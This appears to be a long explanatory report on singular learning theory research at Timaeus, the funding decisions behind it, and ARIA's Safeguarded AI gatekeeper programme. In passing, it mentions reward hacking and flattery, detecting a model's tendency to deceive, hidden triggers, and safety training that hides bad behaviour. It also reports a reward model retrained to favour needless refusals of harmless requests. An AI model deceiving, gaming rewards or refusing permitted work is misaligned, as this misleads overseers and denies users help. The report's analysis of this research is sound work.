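In another experiment, small transformers learned to solve linear regression problems from examples. With an intermediate number of different training problems, the networks first found a general method and later replaced it with one that memorised the training problems. This fits the free energy formula, because memorising gave a lower loss but needed a more complex solution. With many training problems, memorising became too complex and the networks kept the general method. The formula explains this behaviour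 well, but researchers had already observed it, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

Timaeus then refined the LLC by varying the weights of only one attention head, or by measuring the loss on only one kind of text. The refined measure again gave descriptive findings. In the small language model, it showed heads taking on distinct roles during training, such as induction or matching brackets, with some specialising in code and others in prose.

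Ji and colleagues independently tested the link between geometry and function, with mixed results. They first removed and edited parts of Pythia-1B to identify the 26 of its 144 components that help it close brackets. They measured the geometry separately, at 154 points in training. In the finished model, ranking the components by estimated LLC agreed fairly well with ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, for which they had not identified the components involved.

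The results over the course of training are more worrying for anyone hoping to spot a growing capability. A count of the constrained directions, which is close to what the LLC is meant to measure, tracked changes in importance with a correlation of 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for the circuit's own components. A circuit component can become much more important without using any new directions, so the count stays the same. A simpler measure, the sensitivity of the predictions to scaling a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97, although it comes close to measuring the effect of removal directly. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so it does not rule out better results elsewhere.

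### Susceptibilities and spectroscopy

The LLC is a single number, so Timaeus developed susceptibilities to give more detail. A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example. Researchers can estimate it without retraining by sampling weights near the trained ones and checking which quantities rise and fall together.

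Suppose the property is the loss when only one head's weights vary, and it tends to be high in the same samples as the loss on a particular word. Giving that word more weight in training would make those samples less probable, so the property should fall. The covariance between the two losses determines how much it falls.

Timaeus uses these measurements to map a network's internal structure, an approach it calls spectroscopy. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes 780,000 sets of susceptibilities from a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, with each set for one word or symbol in its context. These sets formed clusters corresponding to hundreds of patterns, including ways of starting a sentence, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

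Wang and Murfet report that half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Sparse autoencoders are a more common tool that looks for features in a network's internal activity instead of its weights. The overlap suggests that many of the clusters are real, but nobody predicted them, and the researchers interpreted them after they appeared.

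Bayesian influence functions use almost the same calculation to find which training examples caused a behaviour. Standard influence functions invert a matrix of the loss's curvature, but a singular model has flat directions, so this matrix has no ordinary inverse. The Bayesian version avoids this by taking the covariance, across sampled weights, between the behaviour and the loss on each training example.

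### Steering what a network learns

In what Timaeus calls patterning, researchers choose a change they want in the network, then use the susceptibilities to work out which change in the training data should produce it. This is a stronger test because they have to predict the result before retraining.

Wang and Murfet first tried it on the 3-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to find the words most closely tied to the induction circuit, then multiplied those words' weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each multiplier. They predicted that lowering the weight would delay or prevent induction and raising it would speed induction up. When the multiplier was 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When it was 4, they formed sooner, and the models often had three of them, while unmodified models typically had one. The prediction was correct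 but not very surprising, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it for doing so.

In the second, harder experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly formed, using training data that fitted two rules. The "nested" rule requires every bracket to close in the right order, while the "equal-count" rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out strings such as "))((", on which the rules disagree, so a network's answers to those strings showed which rule it had learned.

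Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models to find strings that should make one rule more complex than the other. They used these strings to design two new training sets and trained 100 networks on each. Both rules gave the same answer on every added string, so the additions provided no direct evidence for either rule.

| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on strings that separate the rules |
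|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" strings added | Towards equal-count | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" strings added | Towards nested | 0.497 |

A network scores 1 if it always follows the nested rule and 0 if it always follows the equal-count rule. Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and the first was almost total. But the second did not happen for the predicted reason. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of equal-count solutions, but they lowered the LLC of both kinds, especially nested ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

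### The first test on a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores answers, and developers train chatbots to earn high scores from it. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. The team measured this bias with the RM-Bench benchmark. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in the benchmark's easy comparisons and the worse one in its hard comparisons.

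The team estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected performance on the benchmark, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. They first set one goal for each difficulty level, then used a finer target with separate goals for each subject. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Original | First target | Finer target |
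|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming, easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The first target raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by about as much, as the team intended. As a side effect, the model became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal when a harmless request sounded alarming.

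The team traced this to 2,112 training comparisons whose weight patterning had cut sharply. In each, the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Restoring their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the damage and kept the gain on hard comparisons. The finer target avoided most of the damage but did worse on the separate benchmark.

Reweighting by susceptibilities performed far better than the cruder method of reweighting by length alone. The weights also worked on related models without new measurements, raising hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points.

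The test has weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledges. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main score, and the researchers consulted the separate benchmark when choosing their settings. They also tried several targets and strengths before choosing one. The changes to the data were far larger than the theory assumes, so Wang and colleagues call the method's success at this strength "an empirical finding of this paper, not a consequence of the theory".

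Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target needed another full training run. A rival method that needs no training reportedly gained up to 13.2 points, though on a different model. Another team's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.5 on the hard comparisons, using 40 million preference pairs. Patterning needs far less data, but conventional data collection has come much closer to solving the problem.

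The experiment is also only indirect evidence for SLT. It targeted benchmark losses rather than learning coefficients, and the link between covariance and response holds for Bayesian posteriors in general. SLT contributes a proof that the estimates approach the right values under ideal sampling of a singular model, but Wang and colleagues concede that the sampling is "not under good theoretical control". The bracket experiment tests SLT more directly, and the predicted change in the LLC did not occur for one of its two data sets.

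### From measurement to safety

Timaeus's path to safety has two parts, which it calls reading and writing. Developers would monitor a model's geometry during training to detect important structure as it forms. They would then use susceptibilities to find the data responsible, and change the data mixture to produce a safer structure. This could in principle fix how a model behaves in situations nobody tests, because it would act on the mechanism behind the behaviour.

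Several links in this chain lack evidence at the scale of frontier models, which Timaeus described in 2025 as having hundreds of billions of parameters. These experiments measured susceptibilities in models with at most 9 billion parameters. They detected only harmless structures, such as induction heads and clusters of punctuation. None detected a tendency to deceive or showed what one would look like in the geometry.

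Another gap is that Wang and Murfet changed the data once, before training began, and left adjustments during training to future work. With the reward model, the team had to measure a finished model and then start training again. Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and in spring 2026 Timaeus still listed extending SLT to it as basic research.

Even a perfect steering method would need a target. A benchmark can isolate a preference for long answers by changing the style and keeping the content fixed, but Wang and colleagues expect flattery and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted) to be harder to separate from real quality. Resolution, whose founders include Murfet and Hoogland, says SLT might provide the "knobs" for influencing a model, but the settings would have to come from other research on how people can supervise capable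 AI. It also says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

### Does the theory explain generalisation?

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse has argued that SLT explains less about generalisation than its supporters claim. A network generalises when it is right about cases outside its training data. SLT shows that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, but this explains generalisation only if such solutions tend to be right about new cases. That depends on how the model turns weights into functions.

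The problem appears in a model with one weight, *w*, that outputs (1 − *w*²)*x*⁴ and has squared error as its loss. If the true function is the curve *x*⁴, the best weight is 0, the excess loss grows like *w*⁴ and the coefficient is 1/4. If the true function is a flat line at zero, the best weights are 1 and −1, the excess loss grows like the square of the distance from either one, and the coefficient is 1/2. The curve has the lower coefficient, so by SLT's measure it is simpler than the flat line. Such a model would have a poor bias for most purposes, even though the theory fully applies to it.

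Murfet has discussed a more elaborate example, in which a learner with 15 parameters represents polynomials of degree four. He replied that many parameter settings encode the zero function, that many also encode the competing function, and that he could not immediately say how the two functions' coefficients compared. His reply is a fair warning against guessing a coefficient by counting parameters. It does not answer the general objection, because somebody still has to explain why the functions that are simple for a transformer suit language and the world.

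Timaeus has a better answer for its own purposes, which is that developers can steer a network if they know which solution training will favour and how the data affect this, even if the simplest solution is not the right one. In the bracket experiment, most networks trained on the original data learned the equal-count rule instead of the intended one, but altering the data still changed the outcome. The objection therefore weakens SLT as an explanation of why deep learning works more than it weakens patterning as an engineering method.

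### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner that weighs every possible setting. Real training uses gradient descent, which follows one path from a random start and may stop in a valley that the posterior would give almost no weight. SLT can predict the results of training only if gradient descent and the posterior usually agree. Wang and Murfet say this agreement has some theoretical and experimental support but "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

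They also cite their own results, in which interventions based on the posterior had the predicted effects under ordinary training. This reasonably supports the direction of the effects, but the same experiment also shows why the gap matters. When two solutions fit equally well, the formula gives posterior odds of about *n* to the power of the difference in their coefficients, where *n* is the number of training examples. With a million examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about a million to one, so a Bayesian learner would almost always reach the same solution. But the 100 networks trained on the original bracket data split between the two rules, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the data. Unless the two coefficients were nearly equal, gradient descent was not following the posterior closely.

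For safety, developers would need to know how often training departs from the posterior and whether any of those departures produce dangerous structures. A method that shifts the average outcome could still leave an occasional network with the wrong mechanism.

### Timaeus's timetable and its early tools

In early 2025, Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within 6–12 months, and expected the theory to lead to more robust alignment methods after two years or more. It also planned to extend its techniques to models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025, and possibly to hundreds of billions.

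Progress has fallen behind the shorter of these horizons. The clearest practical result, the improved reward model, came in September 2026, about a year and a half after the plan, and did not involve a frontier system. In spring 2026, Timaeus had about 20 staff and funding from Coefficient Giving, UK AISI and others, and was hiring engineers to run experiments on models of around 100 billion parameters. Resolution now plans for the possibility that superintelligence arrives within a few years. It calls influencing frontier systems in the next two or three years an "immense" challenge and is relying on AI to speed up the research.

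Some of Timaeus's tools could be useful before the theory is complete. Its first two applied projects, with UK AISI, were due in April 2025. One investigated whether SLT could distinguish memorised test answers from real ability. The other looked for limits on how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them. Researchers have since published work on compression in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Timaeus also proposed using SLT to predict how easily attackers could undo a model's safety training or plant a hidden trigger in it.

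Data attribution is probably the most practical tool so far. In the reward model, susceptibilities helped the team find a few thousand comparisons behind a specific fault, and retraining confirmed most of the diagnosis. A developer could use the method without settling whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, because they can check each diagnosis by changing the data and retraining.

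## How private funders backed Timaeus

Timaeus's first backers had to decide whether to fund it before it had run most of the experiments described above. Other funders followed between 2023 and 2026, each deciding in a different way, and the last made a very large bet on a larger organisation that included Timaeus.

### The first $143,200

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund, a charity whose website publishes funding requests along with donors' comments on them. They wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was a viable research programme. Their immediate question was whether training is dominated by phase transitions, meaning abrupt changes in which a network acquires new structure. They promised to:

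- finish analysing these transitions in a toy network that stores more features than it has neurons
- do the same for induction heads
- look for transitions in other networks whose internal structure was already known, and compare what formed at each transition with what was there at the end of training
- assess, in confidence, whether the research might help developers build more capable AI.

The results would be papers submitted to conferences or journals. The team also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

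The money came through regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them decide how to spend it. Manifund launched its regranting programme that year with about $2 million. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) lists four regrantors who together gave this project $143,200: Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Hubinger, formerly of MIRI, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Richardson, who works for Manifund, considers this the ideal case for regranting because donors may know that Hubinger is an expert but can't know what he has learned about a former student.

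Kidd, who co-directed MATS, publicly explained his own $20,000 grant. He thought the research direction was promising, underexplored and a good use for physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety. Hoogland had impressed him as a trainee, and Murfet had impressed him in person. He also wanted Australia, where much of the work would take place, to have its own AI safety group. He had doubts about Hoogland's youth, Murfet's short time in the field and whether the University of Melbourne would be supportive. After reading several posts and watching several talks, he still felt he didn't "entirely grasp the research direction", but he was confident enough to make a grant of this size.

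Kidd based the amount on Hoogland's estimate that one paper would cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time. He paid for half a paper and invited others to pay for the rest. The team needed more money within a week to hire another assistant, and larger funders seemed slower or more reluctant.

This was a reasonable way to decide on $20,000, since a thorough review of SLT could have cost as much as the grant. But the regrantors' judgements were not independent, since Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement and recent grant to the project. Manifund (2025) later wrote that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn. Some of the apparent agreement among these funders may stem from one mentor's opinion of a student. Two theorists, Vanessa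 Kosoy and John Wentworth, also endorsed the agenda.

### Did the six-month test test anything?

The proposal listed milestones but no result at which the team would give up. In mid-2024, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second request on Manifund, declared the first project a success. The team had detected phase transitions in simple models. Larger models changed less sharply, but they developed in stages that the LLC could reveal, and the team argued that the same theory applied to these stages. Adjusting a hypothesis like this is normal in science, but it also means that several different results could have counted as success.

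A test that an unpromising agenda would usually pass should not change a funder's mind much. Suppose an agenda starts with a 10% chance of leading to safer AI, and agendas that will succeed pass the test 95% of the time. If agendas that won't succeed pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance to only about 12%. If they pass 30% of the time, a pass raises it to 26%. These numbers are invented, but the 2023 milestones look closer to the first case, because networks could develop in stages even if knowing this never made them safer.

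The second request was for $670,000 over eight months. It covered four projects nearer to practical safety: a test for hidden triggers, a study of why safety training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, a study of attacks that use very long prompts, and an evaluation based on a model's internal structure. Timaeus received $80,680, or 12% of the request.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, was one of the donors. He praised the team's execution but had not evaluated the research in depth, and asked others not to defer to him on its merits. He was wary of this type of theory because he had seen other elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, explain less about real networks than people hoped. He still donated, partly because he expected Timaeus to recognise if the research reached a dead end and move on to something useful. He disclosed that he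 advised the group informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's shared office.

Hoogland's closing report, posted in August 2026, describes what happened to the four projects. The team never built the detector for hidden triggers, though another researcher completed a similar project using a method closely related to Timaeus's. It also did not do the study of long prompts or publish the main work on evaluations. The study of safety training led to a position paper and then to patterning. Results achieved on an eighth of the budget are a poor test of whether Timaeus keeps its promises. They do show that Gleave was right to bet on the team's ability to change direction, since patterning became its most practical line of research.

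### How the S-Process sets an award

SFF first supported Timaeus in autumn 2023, with $455,000 according to Manifund and $500,000 according to Richardson. SFF's 2025 round is better documented. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, called recommenders, helped allocate Tallinn's money. For each applicant, a recommender states how much each further dollar would be worth. This value usually falls as the grant grows, because an applicant spends its first dollars on its best ideas.

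Here is a simplified example with two recommenders, two applicants and invented ratings.

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on a theory group | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| A on a testing group | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| B on a theory group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B on a testing group | 8 | 7 | 4 |

If A controls $300,000, A funds the three grants with the highest ratings, which are 9, 7 and 6. The theory group gets $100,000 and the testing group gets $200,000, even though A gave the highest rating to a theory group grant. Another $100,000 would go to the theory group, because A rated its next grant 5 and the testing group's next grant 3.

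Suppose A and B control $100,000 each. A funds the theory group and B funds the testing group. If they averaged their ratings and spent the same $200,000 together, the testing group would get all of it, because its averages of 7.5 and 6.5 are both higher than the theory group's 5. So letting each recommender spend separately helps applicants that one person rates highly and another rates poorly. In the real process, recommenders revise their ratings after discussion, Tallinn sets similar values for how much to entrust to each of them, and he can adjust the final amounts.

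The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) awarded Timaeus $276,000 of the $34.33 million it recommended in the round. Three recommenders on the specialised Freedom Track panel accounted for $195,000, and the six on the Main Track, who included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, accounted for $80,000. A simulated recommender that averages everyone's ratings contributed only $1,000, though this figure might have been higher if others had not already funded the group. SFF warns that its awards do not represent the recommenders' average opinion. The award is good evidence that at least one recommender was enthusiastic about Timaeus, but it doesn't show that the recommenders as a whole believed in singular learning theory.

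SFF had already paid only $70,000 of the award, as an advance called a speculation grant. The other $206,000 was a matching pledge of 75 cents for every dollar that Timaeus raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026. To claim all of it, Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 from other donors, so SFF let those donors partly decide how much it would give.

According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), Timaeus would have received $100,000 more if the round had distributed an extra $5 million, or $450,000 more if it had distributed an extra $15 million. Those amounts are 2% and 3% of the extra money, whereas Timaeus received 0.8% of the actual round. Much of its request evidently fell just below the funding cut-off.

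### Open Philanthropy's $1.557 million

Timaeus had already received a larger grant by then. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 to Timaeus for operating expenses. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, which reproduces the funder's description, dates it to January 2025 and says that the sum combines two grants. The stated purpose was to use SLT to understand how training data and network design determine the way models generalise, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment".

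The description includes no estimate of the chance of success, no milestones and no reviewers' opinions, so outsiders can learn much less about this decision than about the funder's smaller first grant to MIRI. Manifund reports that the funder gave Timaeus another $2 million in 2025.

By January 2025, Open Philanthropy could have seen LLC estimates for models with hundreds of millions of parameters and several papers describing how small networks develop. The first experiments in which Timaeus used the theory to change what a network learned, Wang and Murfet's work on patterning, came out a year later. The grant was therefore a bet that a good way of measuring networks would lead to a way of controlling what they learn.

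### The merger and the $160 million grant

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team announced a new non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) followed within weeks. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant announcement to the week of 10 July.

Resolution and Coefficient Giving have both confirmed that the grant is $160 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and the announcement does not say how many years the money should last. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026)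 calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

The purpose is much broader than that of the January 2025 grant. Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe, before anybody trains a superintelligence, that the system will behave well in situations its developers can't control. It argues that theory suits automated research because a proof helps distinguish real from apparent progress, but it is not confident that such research will work in time. If its methods fail, Resolution hopes to show why alignment is hard and to warn people publicly. The grant would then still have some value, but this also makes failure harder to define, since an organisation that finds only obstacles could still claim to have done its job.

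Coefficient Giving's published reasons for the grant are brief. It says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and describes Resolution as an organisation for scaling up rigorous alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist. Its reasons don't mention SLT or Timaeus.

### How much of the money is a bet on SLT?

Resolution lists five research areas that interest it:

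- scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves
- learning theory, which includes SLT, other theories of deep learning and a field called computational mechanics
- heuristic arguments of the kind ARC studies
- game theory
- personas, meaning the recurring patterns in how a model behaves.

It plans to begin with only some of these and has not published a budget for any of them. If it divided the $108 million base equally among the five areas and SLT received a third of the learning theory money, SLT would get about $7 million. If SLT received half the base, it would get $54 million. The true figure could fall outside this range.

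The staff list is more favourable to SLT. Four of the seven named founders came from Timaeus, and Murfet is one of the two senior scientists whose reputations Resolution cites. Irving's team had worked with Timaeus before the merger, so he had seen the research more closely than most funders could. His decision to build an organisation with the Timaeus researchers is probably better evidence for SLT than the size of the grant. But he may value Murfet and his colleagues mainly as mathematicians who could work on other problems, and Resolution says all of its bets could fail.

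### A funder in a hurry

The grant came while Coefficient Giving was rapidly expanding its funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building. It committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The January 2025 grant to Timaeus was about 0.4% of that year's total. Resolution's grant is at most 16% of the total expected for 2026, but nearly equals the 2024 total.

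Coefficient Giving is hurrying mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to have grown enough by then to use the new money well. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. In 2016, it gave MIRI a grant 1/320 the size of Resolution's, and only after an unusually thorough review.

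The decision may have been careful even though it took six weeks, because Irving and Murfet had long public records and the funder already knew Timaeus as a grantee. But neither party has published an independent assessment of the theories involved. Anyone who thinks the questions in the 2016 review were the right ones would want to know who answered them for this decision.

The funder has also changed how it finds projects. As Open Philanthropy, it ran an open call, and its *TAIS RFP research areas* listed the kinds of research it wanted, such as searches for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start ambitious AI safety organisations, particularly staff at the leading AI companies. It didn't say in the announcement that open calls would end. But Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on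 its impact, and one large grant to a new organisation probably takes less staff time than dozens of small ones.

This approach can create organisations that no applicant would have proposed. For theory-first research, it also depends heavily on whom the funder's staff already know and trust. Timaeus began with a public request while larger funders were hesitating.

### Was the first grant worth 53 times its cost?

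Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus like a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a return of 53 times. The regrantors' stake would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had ever budgeted for regranting.

The comparison with $5.2 million is sensitive to its assumptions. If we count only the guaranteed $108 million, the stake is worth slightly less than $5.2 million. In a real start-up, later investors would also have reduced the first investors' share. If each of the three later yearly rounds had sold 20% of the organisation, the $7.6 million would fall to about $3.9 million.

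A more basic problem with counting money raised as a return is that it measures whether later funders were persuaded. Manifund's calculation would give the same answer if SLT turned out to be useless. To a donor who cares about safety, the $32 million is a further cost that only later results can justify. Manifund also chose this grant because it had turned out well. In an appeal for donations, Manifund (2026) argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Karnofsky's caveat about uncounted failures applies here too, and someone would also have to check whether the successes would have happened anyway.

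Hoogland says the regrants let the team start months earlier and helped it win money from SFF. Richardson thinks the other funding would probably have come anyway, but was not guaranteed. If both are right, the regrants mostly gave Timaeus a head start of a few months, with a small chance that it would not have existed without them. That could easily be worth $143,200 if the research matters, since an agenda with only a few years to influence AI cannot make up lost months later.

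### Could the funders have stopped?

| Decision | Amount | What the funder could see |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors, 2023 | $143,200 | A proposal, posts and talks, and the founders' records |
| SFF, autumn 2023 | $455,000 | Much the same, plus the regrantors' public comments |
| Manifund donors, 2024 | $80,680 | LLC measurements and stages of training in small networks |
| Open Philanthropy, January 2025 | $1,557,000 | More papers, and LLC estimates for larger models |
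| SFF, 2025 | $276,000 | The same kind of evidence, plus Open Philanthropy's support |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $160 million, to all of Resolution | Successful patterning experiments on small networks |

The reward-model test appeared about two months after the last of these decisions.

Until the merger, the grants were small enough that any funder could stop without losing much money. In 2024 Timaeus had money only until the following January. At its launch in October 2023, it had said that it could use another $500,000 immediately and would try to raise $1–5 million in 2024 if the research went as it expected. Funders could therefore reconsider as results came in, but none of their published reasons includes a stopping rule. Timaeus also had several funders, so no single refusal was decisive. When Manifund's donors supplied only 12% of the second request, Timaeus dropped some projects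 and continued with money from elsewhere. Having several funders protects a good agenda from one reviewer's mistake, but it can also keep a bad agenda going as long as any of them remains enthusiastic.

Coefficient Giving can hold back up to $52 million of the Resolution grant, but the published conditions measure growth in hiring and computing. An organisation that recruited well could meet them without proving anything. As the sole funder, Coefficient Giving could end most of the work by not renewing the grant, but only after spending at least a large part of the base funding.

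Resolution now has the main say in whether to give up on SLT. Irving could move money from SLT to another research area without closing the organisation, and he would see disappointing results long before an outside funder did. But Resolution promises its research directors substantial autonomy over their own areas, and the people who best understand whether SLT is failing have built their careers on it.

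## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a government programme that changed course

The funders of MIRI and Timaeus influenced those groups' research mostly by deciding whether to give more money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder that also contributes to the Alignment Project, lets its programme directors design programmes and redirect them while the work is under way. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 with the aim of using mathematical guarantees to make powerful AI safe. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part, dropped its planned trials on physical systems, changed the director and refocused the programme on tools for proving software correct.

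### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the first director, built the programme on guaranteed safe AI, the proposal that an AI should act only when a checkable proof shows that harm is unlikely enough according to a model of the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

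Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, combined these parts into a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system operate only within limits that people had agreed for a particular job:

1. Experts and AI assistants write the world model together, and people review every change.
2. They write the safety specification in the same mathematical language.
3. Developers train an AI system for the job, using a form of reinforcement learning designed to make the result easy to verify.
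4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the trained system meets the specification.
5. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The developers deploy the system if the proof passes, and otherwise train it further.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, even if they don't trust the source of the answer.

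Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common doubt:

- **Technical Area 1, scaffolding**, would build the mathematical language and the proof checker, to show that people can specify safety in the real world.
- **Technical Area 2, machine learning**, would train AI systems to write models, find proofs and pass the checks, to show that verified AI can compete with ordinary AI.
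- **Technical Area 3, applications**, would put a verified system to work in an organisation, to show that people would use one.

ARIA has since renumbered these areas, so Technical Area 2 meant machine learning in the 2024 thesis and means applications in the 2026 one.

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning money to a single non-profit. It required the non-profit to have world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board with the sole mission of serving humanity. Dalrymple wanted the non-profit's work kept secret at first, because a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also help people with harmful specifications.

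For his original bet to work, a successful demonstration in one narrow field had to persuade scientists that verified AI was feasible, and the leading developers and governments then had to agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to keep such an agreement if it made the world safe within 15 years and meanwhile gave them more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

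### Balancing a small electricity grid

Grid balancing was one of Dalrymple's suggested demonstrations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system decides every hour how much reserve a small grid should hold, meaning generating capacity that can start at once. Reserve is expensive, so the AI tries to hold as little as it safely can. The world model makes three claims:

- Demand exceeds the forecast by at most 100 megawatts (MW). The model gives no probabilities within this range.
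- The grid depends on two 300 MW power stations. Each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the failures are independent.
- Operators replace a failed station's output by the start of the next hour.

The specification requires the chance of a blackout on any day to be below one in 10,000. In this model, a blackout happens when the shortfall is larger than the reserve.

One part of the proof shows that the neural network holds at least 400 MW in reserve for every forecast and every state of the grid that the model allows. There are infinitely many of these, so the proof divides them into regions and calculates a lower limit on the network's output for each region.

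A reserve of 400 MW covers the worst forecast error and one failed station, so a blackout can happen only if both stations fail in the same hour. The chance of that in any given hour is at most (1/1,000)², or one in a million. Over 24 hours it is at most 24 in a million, or about one in 42,000, so the gatekeeper lets the AI run the grid.

Even with a correct proof, the grid could be unsafe if the model wrongly assumes that the two stations fail independently. If a storm knocks out both stations together once in 10,000 hours, the daily chance of a blackout is about 0.24%, or 24 times the limit. A more cautious model would assume only that a double failure is no more likely than a single one, which allows a blackout chance of up to 2.4% a day. The gatekeeper would then reject the AI until it held 700 MW in reserve, enough to cover the forecast error and the loss of both stations. The guarantee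 would be much more believable, but the grid would need 75% more reserve.

The proof also does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as shortages lasting a few minutes, false readings from a hacked sensor and harms other than blackouts. Dalrymple's sample specification counts a person as harmed only if they would have been safe had the AI done nothing. This sensibly avoids blaming the AI for the storm. But a grid that nobody balances soon fails, so somebody would have to choose a better baseline than inaction, such as the schedule human operators would have followed.

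Real grids are harder because what happens in one hour affects the next. A battery drained at noon is still low at one o'clock. For such systems, a proof can use a danger score, technically called a supermartingale certificate. Suppose the score is never negative, starts at 1, is at least 10,000 in any blackout and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever having a blackout is then at most one in 10,000, because a higher chance would push the average score above 1. An AI system can do the hard part, which is finding a suitable score, and the verifier has to check only one step at a time.

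Dalrymple also planned to check the model against incoming data after deployment. If demand exceeded the forecast by 130 MW, a monitor would detect that the model was wrong and could hand over to a simpler backup controller that always holds 700 MW. In one version of this design, the verifier checks before every action that the backup could still bring the system to safety. The monitor would help little if the first sign of an error were both stations failing at once.

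### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that success in verifying software is weak evidence of what can be verified in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification covered bugs in the code, but not the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cited an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

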